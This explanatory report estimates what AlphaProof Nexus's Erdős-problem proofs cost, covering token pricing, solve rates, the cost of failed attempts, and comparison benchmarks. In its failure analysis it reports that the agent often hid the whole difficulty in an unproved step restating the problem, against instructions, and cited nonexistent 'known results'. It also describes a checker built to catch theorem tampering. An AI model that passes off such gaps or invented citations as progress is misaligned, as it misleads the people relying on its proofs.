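# What AlphaProof Nexus's Erdős solutions cost, and what the price implies for mathematical research

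## What did Google DeepMind report?

AlphaProof Nexus is a system from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that searches for proofs of mathematical statements and writes them in a language that a machine can check. On 21 May 2026, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) reported in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* that they had run it on 353 open statements from the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. It solved nine, about 2.5 percent, at an inference cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Inference cost is the price of running a trained model on a task, so it excludes the cost of training. The figure also covers only runs that found a proof.

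The paper was revised in June, and *Science* published the peer-reviewed version in October. When that version came out, Johannes Schmitt, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, told the Science Media Center Germany that the paper was an interesting data point for May 2026, but considerably less significant than the proofs OpenAI and Anthropic published later in the year (Schmitt, Thom and Nikolaus 2026, *KI in der Mathematik*). The May paper is still useful because it gives a price and a complete count of the problems tried.

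### Erdős and his problems

Erdős (1913–1996) was one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century and a leading figure in number theory, the study of whole numbers, and combinatorics, the study of counting and arranging things. He was also famous for the many questions he posed, some easy and some very hard. He offered cash prizes for some of them, setting the amount by how difficult or important he thought the question was.

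In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, launched erdosproblems.com, an online catalog that now holds more than 1,200 Erdős problems. Each has a number and a discussion thread. The threads attract serious people, including Terence Tao, arguably the best-known mathematician alive. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes an exchange in which Wouter van Doorn posted partial progress on a problem, Tao claimed to have found a flaw in it, and van Doorn persuaded him otherwise.

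A problem listed as "open" on the site may already have a solution sitting unnoticed in an old paper. The problems also vary widely. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) introduce a test of AI systems on 68 harder problems from the catalog. They write that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved were obscure, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. They make exceptions for a few famous problems, none of which is among DeepMind's nine.

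### From an open question to a checked proof

AlphaProof Nexus writes its proofs with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model, which is an AI system that reads and writes text. Companies charge for such models by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of one, so searching for a proof costs money. Mathematics from language models can look convincing but be wrong, so an expert has to read every line. To avoid this, Tsoukalas and colleagues have the model write in Lean, a programming language for mathematics whose checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid.

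Lean uses the word "sorry" as a placeholder for a missing proof. A file containing "sorry" still compiles, with a warning about the gap. An open problem in Lean is therefore a precisely stated theorem with "sorry" in place of its proof, and solving the problem means replacing "sorry" with a proof.

Someone first has to write the claim in Lean. Google DeepMind maintains Formal Conjectures, a public collection of such formal statements that it released in May 2025. Outside contributors also add to it. In *Formal Conjectures*, Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026) report that the collection contains 7,559 statements, including 1,642 open research conjectures. The rest are solved problems and small supporting statements, many of which test whether the definitions behave as they should. Human reviewers check every contribution, but some misformalizations (formal statements that don't match the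 intended meaning of the original question) still get through.

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran their system on all 353 Erdős statements in this collection as of early February 2026. The collection is somewhat selective, as they acknowledge, because contributors write up the problems that are convenient to state in Lean. But running the system on every statement gives the success rate a fixed denominator. Adamczewski and Bloom repeat Tao's complaint that people announce AI's successes in mathematics and keep quiet about its failures. Tsoukalas and colleagues disclose their 344 failures and write that most Erdős problems remain out of reach.

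The system is an agent, a program that lets a language model work in a loop, use tools and react to their output. Its simplest version, the basic agent, gives the model a Lean file with the formal statement and its "sorry". The model edits the file by search and replace. After each edit, Lean compiles the file and returns any error messages, and the model repairs what failed and tries the next step.

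Each such working session is called an episode. When it ends, a separate checker called SafeVerify confirms that the theorem is unchanged and that the model has not added an assumption to make the proof easy. If the file passes and has no "sorry" left, the search is over. If it passes but gaps remain, the model records its findings in the file as a comment, and a new episode begins from there. If the file fails, the program goes back to the previous version. Only the file carries over between episodes. The standing instructions warn the model that some of the problems may be open and encourage it with the story of George Dantzig, who solved two famous unsolved problems in statistics because he thought they were homework.

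The full agent, which found the nine solutions, runs ten of these sessions at once on a shared pool of drafts. A faster model ranks the drafts so that the sessions work more on the better ones. The agent can also send individual gaps to AlphaProof, an older DeepMind system for proving statements in Lean.

Anyone can check the results, since the authors published the Lean files and ordinary written proofs of the main ones. But AlphaProof Nexus itself is not publicly available, as Schmitt pointed out.

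### One solved problem: #125

Problem #125 concerns two lists of numbers. The first contains the sums of distinct powers of 3, which begin 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, 12, 13. The second contains the sums of distinct powers of 4, which begin 0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17, 20, 21. Which whole numbers are the sum of one number from each list?

You can reach every number up to 61. You cannot reach 62 or 63, because the powers below 64 add up to at most 40 + 21 = 61 and the next power on either list is 64. There are more gaps further out. Erdős asked whether the reachable numbers still make up at least some fixed positive share of all numbers, however far out you look, or in technical terms, whether the set has positive lower density.

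According to *On sums of distinct powers of 3 and 4* (Hasler and Melfi, 2024), Erdős conjectured in 1996 that the set has positive density. Hasler and Melfi proved that the count of its members up to x grows at least as fast as x to the power 0.97777. Even a set that grows this fast can have density zero, so their result left the conjecture open.

The agent proved that the answer is no. Its argument uses larger versions of the gap at 62. Some powers of 3 and 4 lie close together, such as 243 and 256, and there are larger pairs whose ratio is as close to 1 as one likes. If a very close pair has size about M, the smaller powers of 3 add up to at most about half of M, and the smaller powers of 4 to about a third of M. Together they can fill only about five sixths of a stretch of length M, so roughly a sixth of it stays empty. The same is true of every later stretch that matters for the count,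 so the share of reachable numbers is multiplied by about five sixths. The written proof needs only a factor of 0.99. Choosing a much larger pair lowers the share again, and repeating this brings it as close to zero as one wants.

So the lower density is zero. Commenters on Bloom's site noted that the proof doesn't determine whether the share rises again between these low points or tends to zero. The proof still settles Erdős's question in the form the agent received.

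### What the number nine counts

The figures of nine and 353 are both counts of formal statements. The 353 include separate parts of one problem, and variants of differing strength from the commentary around a problem. Adamczewski and Bloom note in a footnote that the nine span seven numbered problems, and they describe only four of the seven as unambiguously resolved.

| Statement | What it asks | Status of the whole problem, September 2026 |
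|---|---|---|
| #12 (i) | If no member of an infinite set divides the sum of two larger members, can the set keep at least a fixed multiple of √N members up to N? | Open (third part unsettled) |
| #12 (ii) | Is there a fixed c > 0 such that every set of this kind has fewer than N^(1−c) members up to N, for infinitely many N? | Open (third part unsettled) |
| #26, Tenenbaum's variant | Take numbers whose reciprocals add up to infinity. Can one shift them all by the same amount so that nearly every integer is a multiple of one of them? | Resolved |
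| #125 | Do sums of distinct powers of 3 and of 4 keep a fixed share of all numbers? | Resolved |
| #138, differences variant | Do the gaps between successive van der Waerden numbers grow without limit? | Open (only the variant settled) |
| #152 | In a set whose pairwise sums are all different, how many of those sums must stand alone, with neither neighboring integer also a sum? | Resolved |
| #741 (i) | If the pairwise sums of a set have positive density, can one split the set so that both parts have this property? | Marked solved (one reading open) |
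| #741 (ii) | Is there a set whose pairwise sums cover every number, but which nobody can split so that the sums within each part have bounded gaps? | Marked solved |
| #846 | If every finite selection from an infinite set of points contains a fixed share with no three on a line, is the whole set a finite union of sets with no three on a line? | Resolved |

Problem #12 dates from a 1970 paper by Erdős and András Sárközy, and later mathematicians had published partial results on it. It asks how crowded a set can be if no member divides the sum of two larger ones. For any exponent c below 1, the agent built such a set with at least N^c members up to N, once N is large enough, so the answer to (i) is yes and the answer to (ii) is no. The answer to (ii) implies the answer to (i), but they appear as two successes because contributors had written them as separate theorems and the agent found a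 proof of each. The third part, whether the reciprocals of such a set can add up to infinity, remains open and seems difficult. After DeepMind shared the proofs, it turned out that a minor adjustment to the construction in the 1970 paper would have answered both questions, but nobody had published that adjustment in 56 years.

Problem #138 concerns the van der Waerden number W(k), the smallest N such that, however you color the numbers from 1 to N red and blue, some k equally spaced numbers will share a color. For example, W(3) is 9 and W(4) is 35. The main problem, how fast W(k) grows, is still open. The agent settled a side question, also from Erdős, about whether the gap between W(k) and W(k + 1) grows without limit. It does, because the gap is always at least k.

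The proof is one paragraph long. It starts with a coloring of the first W(k) − 1 numbers that contains no k equally spaced numbers of one color, then adds k more numbers one at a time. Each new number is colored red unless that would complete k + 1 equally spaced reds, in which case it is colored blue. A short calculation shows that red and blue can never both be forbidden. The resulting bound is weak, since it guarantees a gap of at least 3 between W(3) and W(4) when the true gap is 26, but the only question was whether the gaps grow, and the bound is enough to show that they do.

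Problem #741 is ambiguous because "density" can be defined in several ways. Part (i) supposes that the pairwise sums of a set A have positive density, and asks whether A can always be divided into two parts, each with pairwise sums of positive density. The contributors first took the phrase literally, to mean that the share of numbers covered approaches a limit above zero. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 741*, the problem's page in Formal Conjectures, records that the agent disproved that version. Bloom then suggested that Erdős had probably meant upper density, which requires only that the share keep returning to some level above zero. After the statement was amended, the agent proved that the answer is yes. A third reading, with lower density, was still open in September, although Bloom's site marks the problem as solved. For part (ii), which did not have this ambiguity, the agent constructed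 a set of the required kind.

Two of the four clean cases are also related to other work. Imre Ruzsa had already found a simple counterexample to the original question in #26. The agent refuted a weaker claim that Gérald Tenenbaum had proposed in its place, which is a stronger result than refuting the original. For #846, an internal OpenAI model reached the same answer independently, and a commenter noticed that it also follows from an argument that Christian Reiher, Vojtěch Rödl and Marcelo Sales published in 2024. This fits Schmitt's impression that mathematicians saw some of the solutions as real progress on small questions that people had tried and failed to solve, and others as partial or parallel to existing papers that nobody had recognized as a route to a proof.

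Lean accepted nine theorems, which is the right measure of how often the search succeeded. Only five of Bloom's numbered problems now count as solved, the four clean cases plus #741.

### The integer sequence conjectures

Tsoukalas and colleagues also ran the agent on 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), where mathematicians record sequences of whole numbers and the patterns they suspect in them. The agent proved 44 of the conjectures, or about 9 percent.

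This set was chosen differently from the Erdős one. Google DeepMind began with 2,649 open conjectures and had Gemini choose 500 that were non-trivial and interesting, were not famous open problems, and looked like good candidates for automated proof. A second Gemini-based program wrote the formal statements, and an upgrade to Lean later made eight of them unusable, leaving 492. The higher solve rate is hard to compare with the 2.5 percent for Erdős statements because a model picked these conjectures partly for looking provable. It is also unclear how much the 44 proofs matter to mathematicians, since Adamczewski and Bloom describe the 492 conjectures as being of uncertain mathematical significance. The price of a few hundred dollars applies only to the Erdős problems.

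## How was the figure of a few hundred dollars calculated?

The figure is an estimate of what an outside customer would have paid Google for the same use of its language models. Tsoukalas and colleagues multiplied the number of tokens used by Google's public prices and averaged the result over the runs that found a proof. Their detailed costs come from a later experiment, in which they ran four versions of the agent again on the nine statements they had already solved.

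### From tokens to dollars

Google charges different prices for three kinds of token, so the formula has three terms:

cost = (new input tokens × input price) + (cached input tokens × cached price) + (output tokens × output price)

Input is the text the model is sent, such as its instructions, the Lean file and the compiler's error messages. Output is the text it generates, including its reasoning before each edit. Cached input is text the model was sent earlier in the session. The model retains nothing between requests, so the program has to send the whole conversation again before every edit. Google keeps a processed copy of the earlier part and charges much less for it.

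The full agent also uses a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, to rank the drafts seven at a time, so its cost is the sum of two such calculations.

In May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $2 per million tokens of new input and $12 per million tokens of output, according to that month's *Gemini API pricing guide*. Gemini 3 Flash cost a quarter as much, at $0.50 and $3. Cached input for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $0.20 per million tokens, a tenth of the price of new input, according to ToolCanopy's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview API pricing*. Google Cloud's own price list, *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, gives the same three prices for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

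This example applies the formula to one episode, using invented token counts. The first message, which contains the instructions and the Lean file, is 10,000 tokens. The model then makes 90 edits, the full agent's limit per episode. For each edit, the model writes 1,000 tokens and Lean returns 500.

| Kind of token | Number in the episode | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 143,500 | $2.00 | $0.29 |
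| Cached input | 6,764,000 | $0.20 | $1.35 |
| Output | 90,000 | $12.00 | $1.08 |
| Total | | | $2.72 |

Half of the bill is for processing earlier text again. The model's output is sent back to it as new input on the next turn and as cached input on every turn after that. By the 90th edit, the program is sending 143,500 tokens to get 1,000 back. Without Google's discount for cached text, the same episode would cost $14.90.

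If the full agent's ten sessions each go through ten such episodes before one session completes the proof, the proving model costs $272. Ranking the drafts with Gemini 3 Flash adds $2.50 if it takes 2 million tokens of new input and half a million of output. On these assumptions, "a few hundred dollars" pays for about a hundred long episodes.

Tsoukalas and colleagues priced every request to Gemini 3.1 Pro at the rate for requests of up to 200,000 tokens, which could make their cost estimates too low. When a request is longer than that, Google doubles the input prices and raises the output price by half, for every token in the request. This makes no difference in the example above, because the conversation never gets that long. But with twice as much text per edit, it would pass the limit at the 65th edit, and the episode would cost $6.94 instead of the $5.24 given by the paper's method.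 The size of the error depends on how long the real sessions grew.

They also used the standard price. Google Cloud lists a priority service at 1.8 times that price and a half-price service for customers who can wait for answers. The half-price service might not have saved money here, because Google lists no cached price for Gemini 3.1 Pro under it. If Google charged the half-price input rate of $1 per million tokens for all the rereading in the example, the episode would cost $7.45.

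### Rerunning the nine solved statements

The original search through the 353 statements used only the full agent. To learn which of its parts were worth paying for, Tsoukalas and colleagues later compared it with three simpler designs on the nine statements it had solved. These were the basic agent alone, the basic agent with access to the older DeepMind prover AlphaProof, and the basic agent with the shared, ranked pool of drafts but no AlphaProof.

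The full agent and the version with only the shared pool both need ten sessions working together. The team made ten attempts per statement with each.

In the other two designs the sessions share nothing, so there was no need to run them as a team. Tsoukalas and colleagues made 100 separate attempts per statement, each with a single session, and grouped them afterwards into sets of K attempts, with K equal to 1, 3, 6 or 10. Each set stands in for a team of K sessions running side by side. With K = 10, for example, the 100 attempts make ten sets of ten. (The paper's text gives the size of a set as 100/K, which must be a slip, because its charts label K as the number of attempts grouped together.)

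A set counts as a success if at least one of its attempts found a proof. In a real team, every attempt would stop as soon as one succeeded, so the cost of a successful set is the total that all its attempts had spent by the time of the first proof. If ten attempts each spend $5 an hour and the first proof arrives after six hours, the set costs $300, although the attempt that found the proof spent only $30. A set with no proof lowers the solve rate, but its cost isn't included in the average.

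The reported cost therefore depends heavily on K. Suppose that 10 of the 100 single attempts succeed, each after spending $30. With K = 1, the solve rate is 10 percent and the average cost is $30. With K = 10, six or seven of the ten sets would typically contain a success, and each of those sets would cost about $300. The same 100 attempts now give a solve rate of about two thirds and a cost ten times higher. The $30 figure is low because it excludes the 90 failed attempts. The larger sets include much of that spending, so they give a better estimate of what someone would have to pay. In the paper's charts, costs and solve rates both rise as K grows, but the solve rate rises less at higher budgets.

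A second limitation is that the full agent had already solved all nine statements once, so the reruns measure the cost of repeating a success on a problem already known to be within reach.

Every rerun had a 48-hour time limit, and some of the successful ones took about 40 hours. Aarhus University, where co-author Gergely Bérczi works, describes the system as working on its own for hours or days.

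### How much the costs varied

The table below gives the results for the basic agent in sets of ten and for the full agent. Each percentage is out of ten tries. The last column gives the highest average cost of any design the team tested on that statement, including smaller versions of the full agent with one, three or six sessions. These costs are approximate because they come from the chart scales in the paper's May version.

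| Statement | Solve rate, basic agent in sets of ten | Solve rate, full agent | Highest average cost of any design |
|---|---|---|---|
| #12 (i) | 100% | 80% | about $1,400 |
| #12 (ii) | 100% | 90% | about $600 |
| #26, Tenenbaum's variant | 100% | 100% | about $400 |
| #125 | 10% | 50% | about $800 |
| #138, differences variant | 100% | 100% | about $350 |
| #152 | 80% | 10% | about $1,000 |
| #741 (i) | 100% | 90% | about $300 |
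| #741 (ii) | 100% | 100% | about $22 |
| #846 | 100% | 100% | about $300 |

The cheapest statement by far was #741 (ii), with average costs of about $5 to $22 depending on the design. For five others (#12 (ii), #26, #138, #741 (i) and #846), the averages were roughly $50 to $600. "A few hundred dollars" is a reasonable summary of those five, but it is much too high for #741 (ii) and too low for some of the designs on #12 (i), #125 and #152.

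The $1,400 for #12 (i) comes from one of the smaller versions of the full agent, whereas the four main designs all averaged about $600 or less on that statement. On #152, however, some of the main designs averaged around $1,000.

Some of these averages come from a single success. The full agent proved #152 in only one of its ten reruns, and the basic agent proved #125 in only one of its ten sets. Both figures leave out what was spent on the nine failures. The version with the shared pool but no AlphaProof never proved #125, so it has no cost for that problem.

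Costs also varied a lot between successful runs of the same design on the same statement. Tsoukalas and colleagues single out #12 (ii) and #152 as especially variable. The most expensive successful runs in the experiment cost around $1,700. A language model's output is partly random, so two runs that start from the same file soon diverge. One may find the right construction in the first hour, while another spends a day on an idea that doesn't work.

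With at most ten successes, a single long run can change the average considerably. For example, nine runs at $200 and one at $1,700 average $350. The team estimated the uncertainty of the basic agent's averages from its 100 attempts, but gave no such estimate for the full agent because more attempts would have been too expensive. Small differences in cost between the designs therefore mean little.

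Aarhus University calls a few hundred dollars the "typical cost" of a problem. This is a better description than "the cost per problem", which suggests that anyone could expect to pay the same for the next one.

### What the figure leaves out

The formula counts only the tokens of the two Gemini models. It leaves out AlphaProof, which runs separately on Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Tsoukalas and colleagues estimate that AlphaProof used about 27.5 TPU hours per problem, worth about $60, or a little over $2 an hour. The charts omit this amount for both designs that use AlphaProof.

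The $60 could easily have been higher. The team ran AlphaProof in a cheap mode that searches for a proof directly, rather than a more expensive one that first trains on variants of the problem. They limited the full agent to five AlphaProof requests per episode and usually stopped a search after 400 simulated steps. The program also stored every result, so AlphaProof never worked on the same gap twice.

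The extra $60 adds a fifth to the cost of a problem that takes $300 in tokens. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that including it didn't change the comparison between the designs beyond the margin of error. The proportional increase would be largest for #741 (ii), where $60 is several times the token cost, but $60 is a general figure, and a run that ended so quickly probably used AlphaProof much less.

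The following are also missing from the figure:

- **The search through the other 344 statements.** The authors call finding the solvable statements "a significant computational investment". This is probably the largest omission for anyone who doesn't know in advance which problems will yield.
- **Running Lean.** Compiling the file takes ordinary computer time, and the formula has no term for it.
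- **Writing the formal statements.** The agent started from files that the contributors to Formal Conjectures had already written and reviewed.
- **Staff.** The paper has 20 authors. Some built the system, while others checked the solutions or turned the Lean proofs into ordinary mathematical prose.
- **Training.** Google trained Gemini and AlphaProof before any of this began. A customer pays for some of that indirectly, if Google sets its token prices high enough to recover it.

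How much these omissions matter depends on what you want to know. A mathematician who already has a formal statement and a Gemini account can ignore the cost of training and most of the staff, because Google has already paid for them. Someone starting from a question in an old paper also has to count the work of stating it in Lean. A funder deciding whether to build a similar system from scratch would learn very little from the token price.

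### Why the authors used dollars

Google runs Gemini on its own equipment, so it didn't pay a few hundred dollars for each of these proofs. Its real cost was chips, electricity and data centers, plus what it could have earned by renting out the same machines. That cost may have been well below the list price, which normally includes a profit.

List prices also change for commercial reasons. On Google Cloud's list, for example, a temporary promotion set the input price of Gemini 4 Argon, a newer model, at $2 per million tokens until the end of November 2026. The price rose to $4 on 1 December. A proof that took the same number of tokens would have cost a customer twice as much in December as in November, with no change in the computing.

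Tsoukalas and colleagues use dollars anyway, partly because dollars directly measure the barrier to reproducing their work. The list price is right for that purpose because other researchers would have to pay it. The team adds that it doesn't mean the figure as a comparison with the cost of human mathematicians.

Their other reason is that dollars allow a fair comparison between agents that use different models. The full agent uses Gemini 3 Flash for some of its tokens, and each of those costs a quarter as much as a Gemini 3.1 Pro token. Counting tokens would therefore make the full agent look more expensive than it is. Counting hours would not work either, since ten sessions running at once use far more computing per hour than one does.

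The argument about reproduction applies best to the basic agent. The paper includes the agent's complete instructions and an outline of its program, and the agent needs only Lean, a proof checker and a model that anyone can rent. Another group could build something very similar and expect to pay roughly the published costs on the same nine statements. To do the same with the full agent, they would need Google to give them access to AlphaProof, or another prover to replace it.

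## What does a solution cost once failed attempts are counted?

If a failed search cost at least as much as a successful one, the nine solutions cost more than $10,000 each. Nobody outside Google DeepMind can give an exact figure, because Tsoukalas and colleagues didn't publish what the failed searches cost.

An agent can fail through bad luck on a problem that it sometimes solves. Trying again will then work eventually, and the cost of the solution depends on how many attempts it takes. An agent can also fail because the problem is beyond its ability, in which case more attempts add to the cost without producing a solution.

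### Unlucky runs on a solvable problem

Suppose an agent solves a problem in a share r of its attempts, and you keep trying until it succeeds. On average you will need 1/r attempts. One of them is the success, which leaves 1/r − 1 failures, or (1 − r)/r. So:

expected cost = cost of a success + (1 − r)/r × cost of a failure

At a solve rate of 90 percent, you pay for one failed attempt for every nine solutions. At 50 percent, you pay for one failed attempt per solution, and at 10 percent, you pay for nine.

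*Cost-of-Pass* (2025), a paper on the economics of language models, defines this quantity as the average cost of an attempt divided by the solve rate, r. The two definitions are equivalent because the average attempt costs r times the cost of a success plus (1 − r) times the cost of a failure. If the solve rate is zero, the cost of a solution is infinite.

Failures usually cost more than successes, because a proof ends an attempt early while a failure runs to the time limit, which was 48 hours in DeepMind's reruns. If the full agent spent $20 an hour, an invented rate, and a typical success took 15 hours, a success would cost $300 and a failure $960. Counting failed attempts, a proof would cost $1,260 on average on #125, where the full agent's measured solve rate was 50 percent, and $8,940 on #152, where it was 10 percent. The expected cost of a proof would therefore differ about sevenfold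 between the two problems, even though a successful run costs the same on both.

Failed attempts can add substantially to the cost of a solution even when an agent is reliable. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that finds a proof for $1 in 80 percent of attempts and for $100 in another 10 percent. The remaining 10 percent cost $100 each and fail. Successful attempts cost $12 on average, but by the formula above a solution costs $23, almost twice as much.

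They also measured costs with their own agent, h1, a simple loop much like DeepMind's basic agent. They ran it with the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16 times on each of six of DeepMind's nine statements. On five of these (#26, #138, #152 and both parts of #12), 82.5 percent of attempts succeeded, and successful runs cost $121 on average. The average for all attempts, including failures, was $138. Dividing that by the solve rate gives about $167 per solution. So the low figure is fairly close for problems that an agent usually solves.

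On the sixth statement, #125, all 16 attempts ended when Lean timed out. With no successes, the cost per successful run is undefined, so Moalla and colleagues had to exclude #125 from the $121 average. This is a general weakness of the measure, because it leaves out the problems on which an agent does worst.

The formula also needs a good estimate of r, and ten attempts don't provide one when success is rare. The full agent solved #152 in one of ten attempts, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 45 percent, or from about one failure per success to several hundred. You also need to know what each attempt cost. *The Retry Tax* (2026), a paper on repeated attempts by AI systems, points out that if you stop at the first success, your spending depends on which attempts you reach, and that when costs vary, you need each attempt's outcome together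 with its cost. DeepMind's charts show cost and outcome together only for the successful attempts.

### Problems the agent never solves

A series of failed attempts can't show that an agent's solve rate is zero. Moalla and colleagues ran the agent h1 on a group theory theorem that mathematicians had already proved. Using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, h1 failed in all 11 attempts, which cost $6,000 and took 255 hours in total. A more elaborate agent, MerLean, proved the theorem with the same model in just over three hours, and h1 succeeded after switching to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With an open problem, repeated failure could also mean that there is no proof to find.

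Problems seem to divide fairly sharply into those an agent can solve and those it can't. Adamczewski and Bloom ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repeatedly on their harder Erdős problems. It solved #74 in all six attempts, #126 in all four, and #548 and #571 in one of three attempts each. It solved none of another 56 conjectures, which they tried two to five times each, for a total of 172 attempts. DeepMind's reruns show a similar consistency on problems already solved, as the full agent solved seven of its nine statements again in at least 80 percent of attempts.

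So DeepMind's 2.5 percent is the share of statements that the agent solved, and you can't use it as r for a single problem. If you tried one of the 344 statements it failed to solve 40 more times, you shouldn't expect a proof.

There are probably some exceptions among the 344. The full agent solved #152 in the original search but in only one of ten reruns, which suggests it was lucky the first time. If the true success rate on problems like this is about 10 percent, we would expect the search to have missed about nine of them for each one it solved. A second search might solve a few of those.

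More of the same effort might not have solved most of the rest. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the best drafts from a random sample of failures and found that the agent had often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved step that restated the original problem in slightly different words, even when instructed not to. In other drafts, it relied on supposedly known results that did not exist.

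If you don't know in advance which problems are solvable, you have to pay for all of them. The cost for a whole collection is therefore:

cost per solution, failures included = total spending ÷ number of problems solved

AlphaProof Nexus solved nine of the 353 Erdős statements and failed on 344, or about 38 failures per solution. If every statement had cost $300, the search would have cost $105,900, or about $11,800 per solution. If each success had cost $300 and each failure $1,000, the total would have been $346,700, or about $38,500 per solution.

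These amounts are illustrative because the true cost of a failure is unknown. They are also based on the number of formal statements solved. If you count only the five numbered problems now listed as solved, the amounts rise to about $21,200 and $69,300 per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom put the cost at roughly $10,000 per solution in their own test, which used a newer model on harder problems.

### What the whole search may have cost

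DeepMind's paper gives no total for the search in dollars, tokens or episodes. Apart from the remark about "a significant computational investment", the only clue is that the agent stopped working on a statement if it had no proof after 3,000 episodes.

Read literally, this means the failed searches ran for 3,000 episodes each, or just over a million episodes for all 344. The cost depends on how many of the 90 permitted edits the agent made in each episode. The full agent's instructions are to aim for 8 to 10 small changes but also to use its available edits exhaustively, so a typical episode could have had anywhere from about 8 edits to 90.

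With the invented token counts from the earlier example, an episode of 10 edits costs about $0.20 and one of 90 edits costs $2.72. The table shows the cost of the whole search at these prices and under the two simpler assumptions above. Every row assumes $300 for each success.

| Assumption about the failures | Cost of each failure | Whole search | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cost as a success | $300 | $105,900 | $11,800 |
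| 3,000 episodes of 10 edits | $590 | $205,000 | $22,800 |
| Round figure | $1,000 | $346,700 | $38,500 |
| 3,000 episodes of 90 edits | $8,160 | $2.8 million | $312,000 |

The cost in the first row is probably too low. If 3,000 episodes cost $300, each one cost 10 cents. At Gemini 3.1 Pro's prices, that buys about 8,300 tokens of output, with nothing left for input. That seems too little for an episode on an open problem, since in the sample episode DeepMind published, the model spends five minutes reasoning before its first edit.

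The last row isn't a strict maximum either, because real edits may have used more tokens than the invented ones. But some failed searches may have ended before the limit, for example because of technical faults. The evidence is thin, but I think a solution most likely cost tens of thousands of dollars.

AlphaProof would add to any of these totals. DeepMind estimates its cost at $60 per problem, which is about $21,000 for the 353 statements, or $2,350 per solution.

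Some of the successes also took more than one search. As with #741 (i), the agent first settled #125 for the wrong kind of density and had to start again on a corrected statement.

### When the low figure is the right one

Most of the known successes would probably cost a few hundred dollars each to reproduce, though #125 and #152 may take several attempts.

It may also be close to what a mathematician would pay for a well-chosen problem. Suppose again that a success costs $300 and a failure $1,000. If the agent can reliably solve half of the problems you pick, you will pay $1,300 per solution on average. If it can solve only one in ten, you will pay $9,300, and at the success rate in DeepMind's search you are back to $38,500. Most of the difference between the low figure and the high one comes from knowing which problems to try.

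The cost of the nine solutions should include all of the failed attempts, because someone who wants proofs has to pay for those too. The failures were also useful, which is a good reason not to call the money wasted. We know the agent's solve rate because of them, and mathematicians who worked with DeepMind on other problems said that even unsuccessful attempts improved their understanding.

The low figure, which averages the cost of successful runs only, is a poor way to compare agents unless their solve rates are given too. An agent with a budget cap of $50 per run can never average more than $50 per successful run, however rarely it succeeds. Raising the cap can make the same agent look more expensive because it then solves some harder problems.

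The low figure, $300, is roughly the average cost for statements that turned out to be solvable, so multiplying it by the number of unsolved problems doesn't give the cost of solving them all. *Formal Conjectures* contains 1,642 open research conjectures, and one $300 attempt at each would cost about $493,000. If the agent solved them at the same rate as the Erdős statements, that would produce about 42 proofs and leave 1,600 conjectures open. Even 42 is probably too many, since a $300 cap would cut off the more expensive successes, and the collection includes hundreds of statements on which the agent has already failed.

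## What have other systems spent per solved problem?

DeepMind didn't publish what its failed searches cost, but two later tests set a fixed budget for every attempt, so the cost of failures can be counted. Including failures, each solution cost roughly $10,000 on hard Erdős problems and between $100 and $200 on little-known conjectures about integer sequences. The successful runs alone cost around $230 on the Erdős problems and $10 or less on the sequences.

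### Hard Erdős problems on a fixed budget

Bloom chose the 68 conjectures in the FrontierMath Erdős test from the 652 problems in the catalog that were still open in August 2026, picking those that seemed most difficult and interesting. If a person solved any one of them, the solution had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by Epoch AI, the research organization that ran the test, gives Bloom's rough estimate that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this caliber.

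Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of the formal statements from Formal Conjectures, the collection DeepMind had used. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, capped at $300 and 72 working hours. It worked alone on a computer that had Lean, mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, but no internet access. It could prove or disprove the conjecture. As in DeepMind's system, a separate checker then had to accept the result.

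The five models tested were a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5. Astra solved two conjectures, #74 for $218 in 15 hours and #126 for $247 in 16 hours. The other four solved none. Every failed attempt used up its budget.

Problem #126 concerns how many different primes must divide the sums of pairs from any n whole numbers. Erdős and Paul Turán proved that this number is at least a fixed multiple of log n. Erdős later asked for a bound that grows faster, and Astra proved one that is a fixed multiple of √n. Ignoring the constants, this raises the guaranteed number of primes for a million whole numbers from about 14 to 1,000.

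Problem #74 is about coloring the points of a network so that no link joins two points of the same color. Suppose every finite piece of an infinite network can be colored with two colors after you delete a few links. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that the whole network might still need infinitely many colors, however few deletions you allow. Astra showed that three colors are always enough if the number of deletions allowed grows slowly enough with the size of the piece.

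### The price correction and the $10,000 estimate

OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when Adamczewski and Bloom ran the test, so their program calculated the cost of each attempt from GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Astra's actual prices were about twice as high, so the attempts that the program stopped at $300 had cost $545 to $572.

They recalculated the cost of every attempt from its token counts and kept only the solutions that had cost at most $300 at the real prices. This removed one result, a disproof of #1 that had cost $405. The correction doesn't affect the failures, since an attempt that failed with more than $500 would also have failed with $300. But the tool that reported Astra's remaining budget used the wrong prices, so when Astra had spent $300, it showed about $160 spent and $140 left. Astra might have worked differently if the tool had shown that the money was running out.

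The estimate of roughly $10,000 per solution comes from dividing $300 by the 3 percent solve rate. More exactly, with a true cap of $300, 66 failures and two successes would have cost $20,265, or $10,133 per solution. That is over 40 times the cost of the average successful run.

The full cost of Astra's run must have been higher. Apart from #1, it had 65 failures at $545 to $572 each, or $35,000 to $37,000 in total. It solved three conjectures, counting #1, which works out to $12,000 to $13,000 per solved conjecture.

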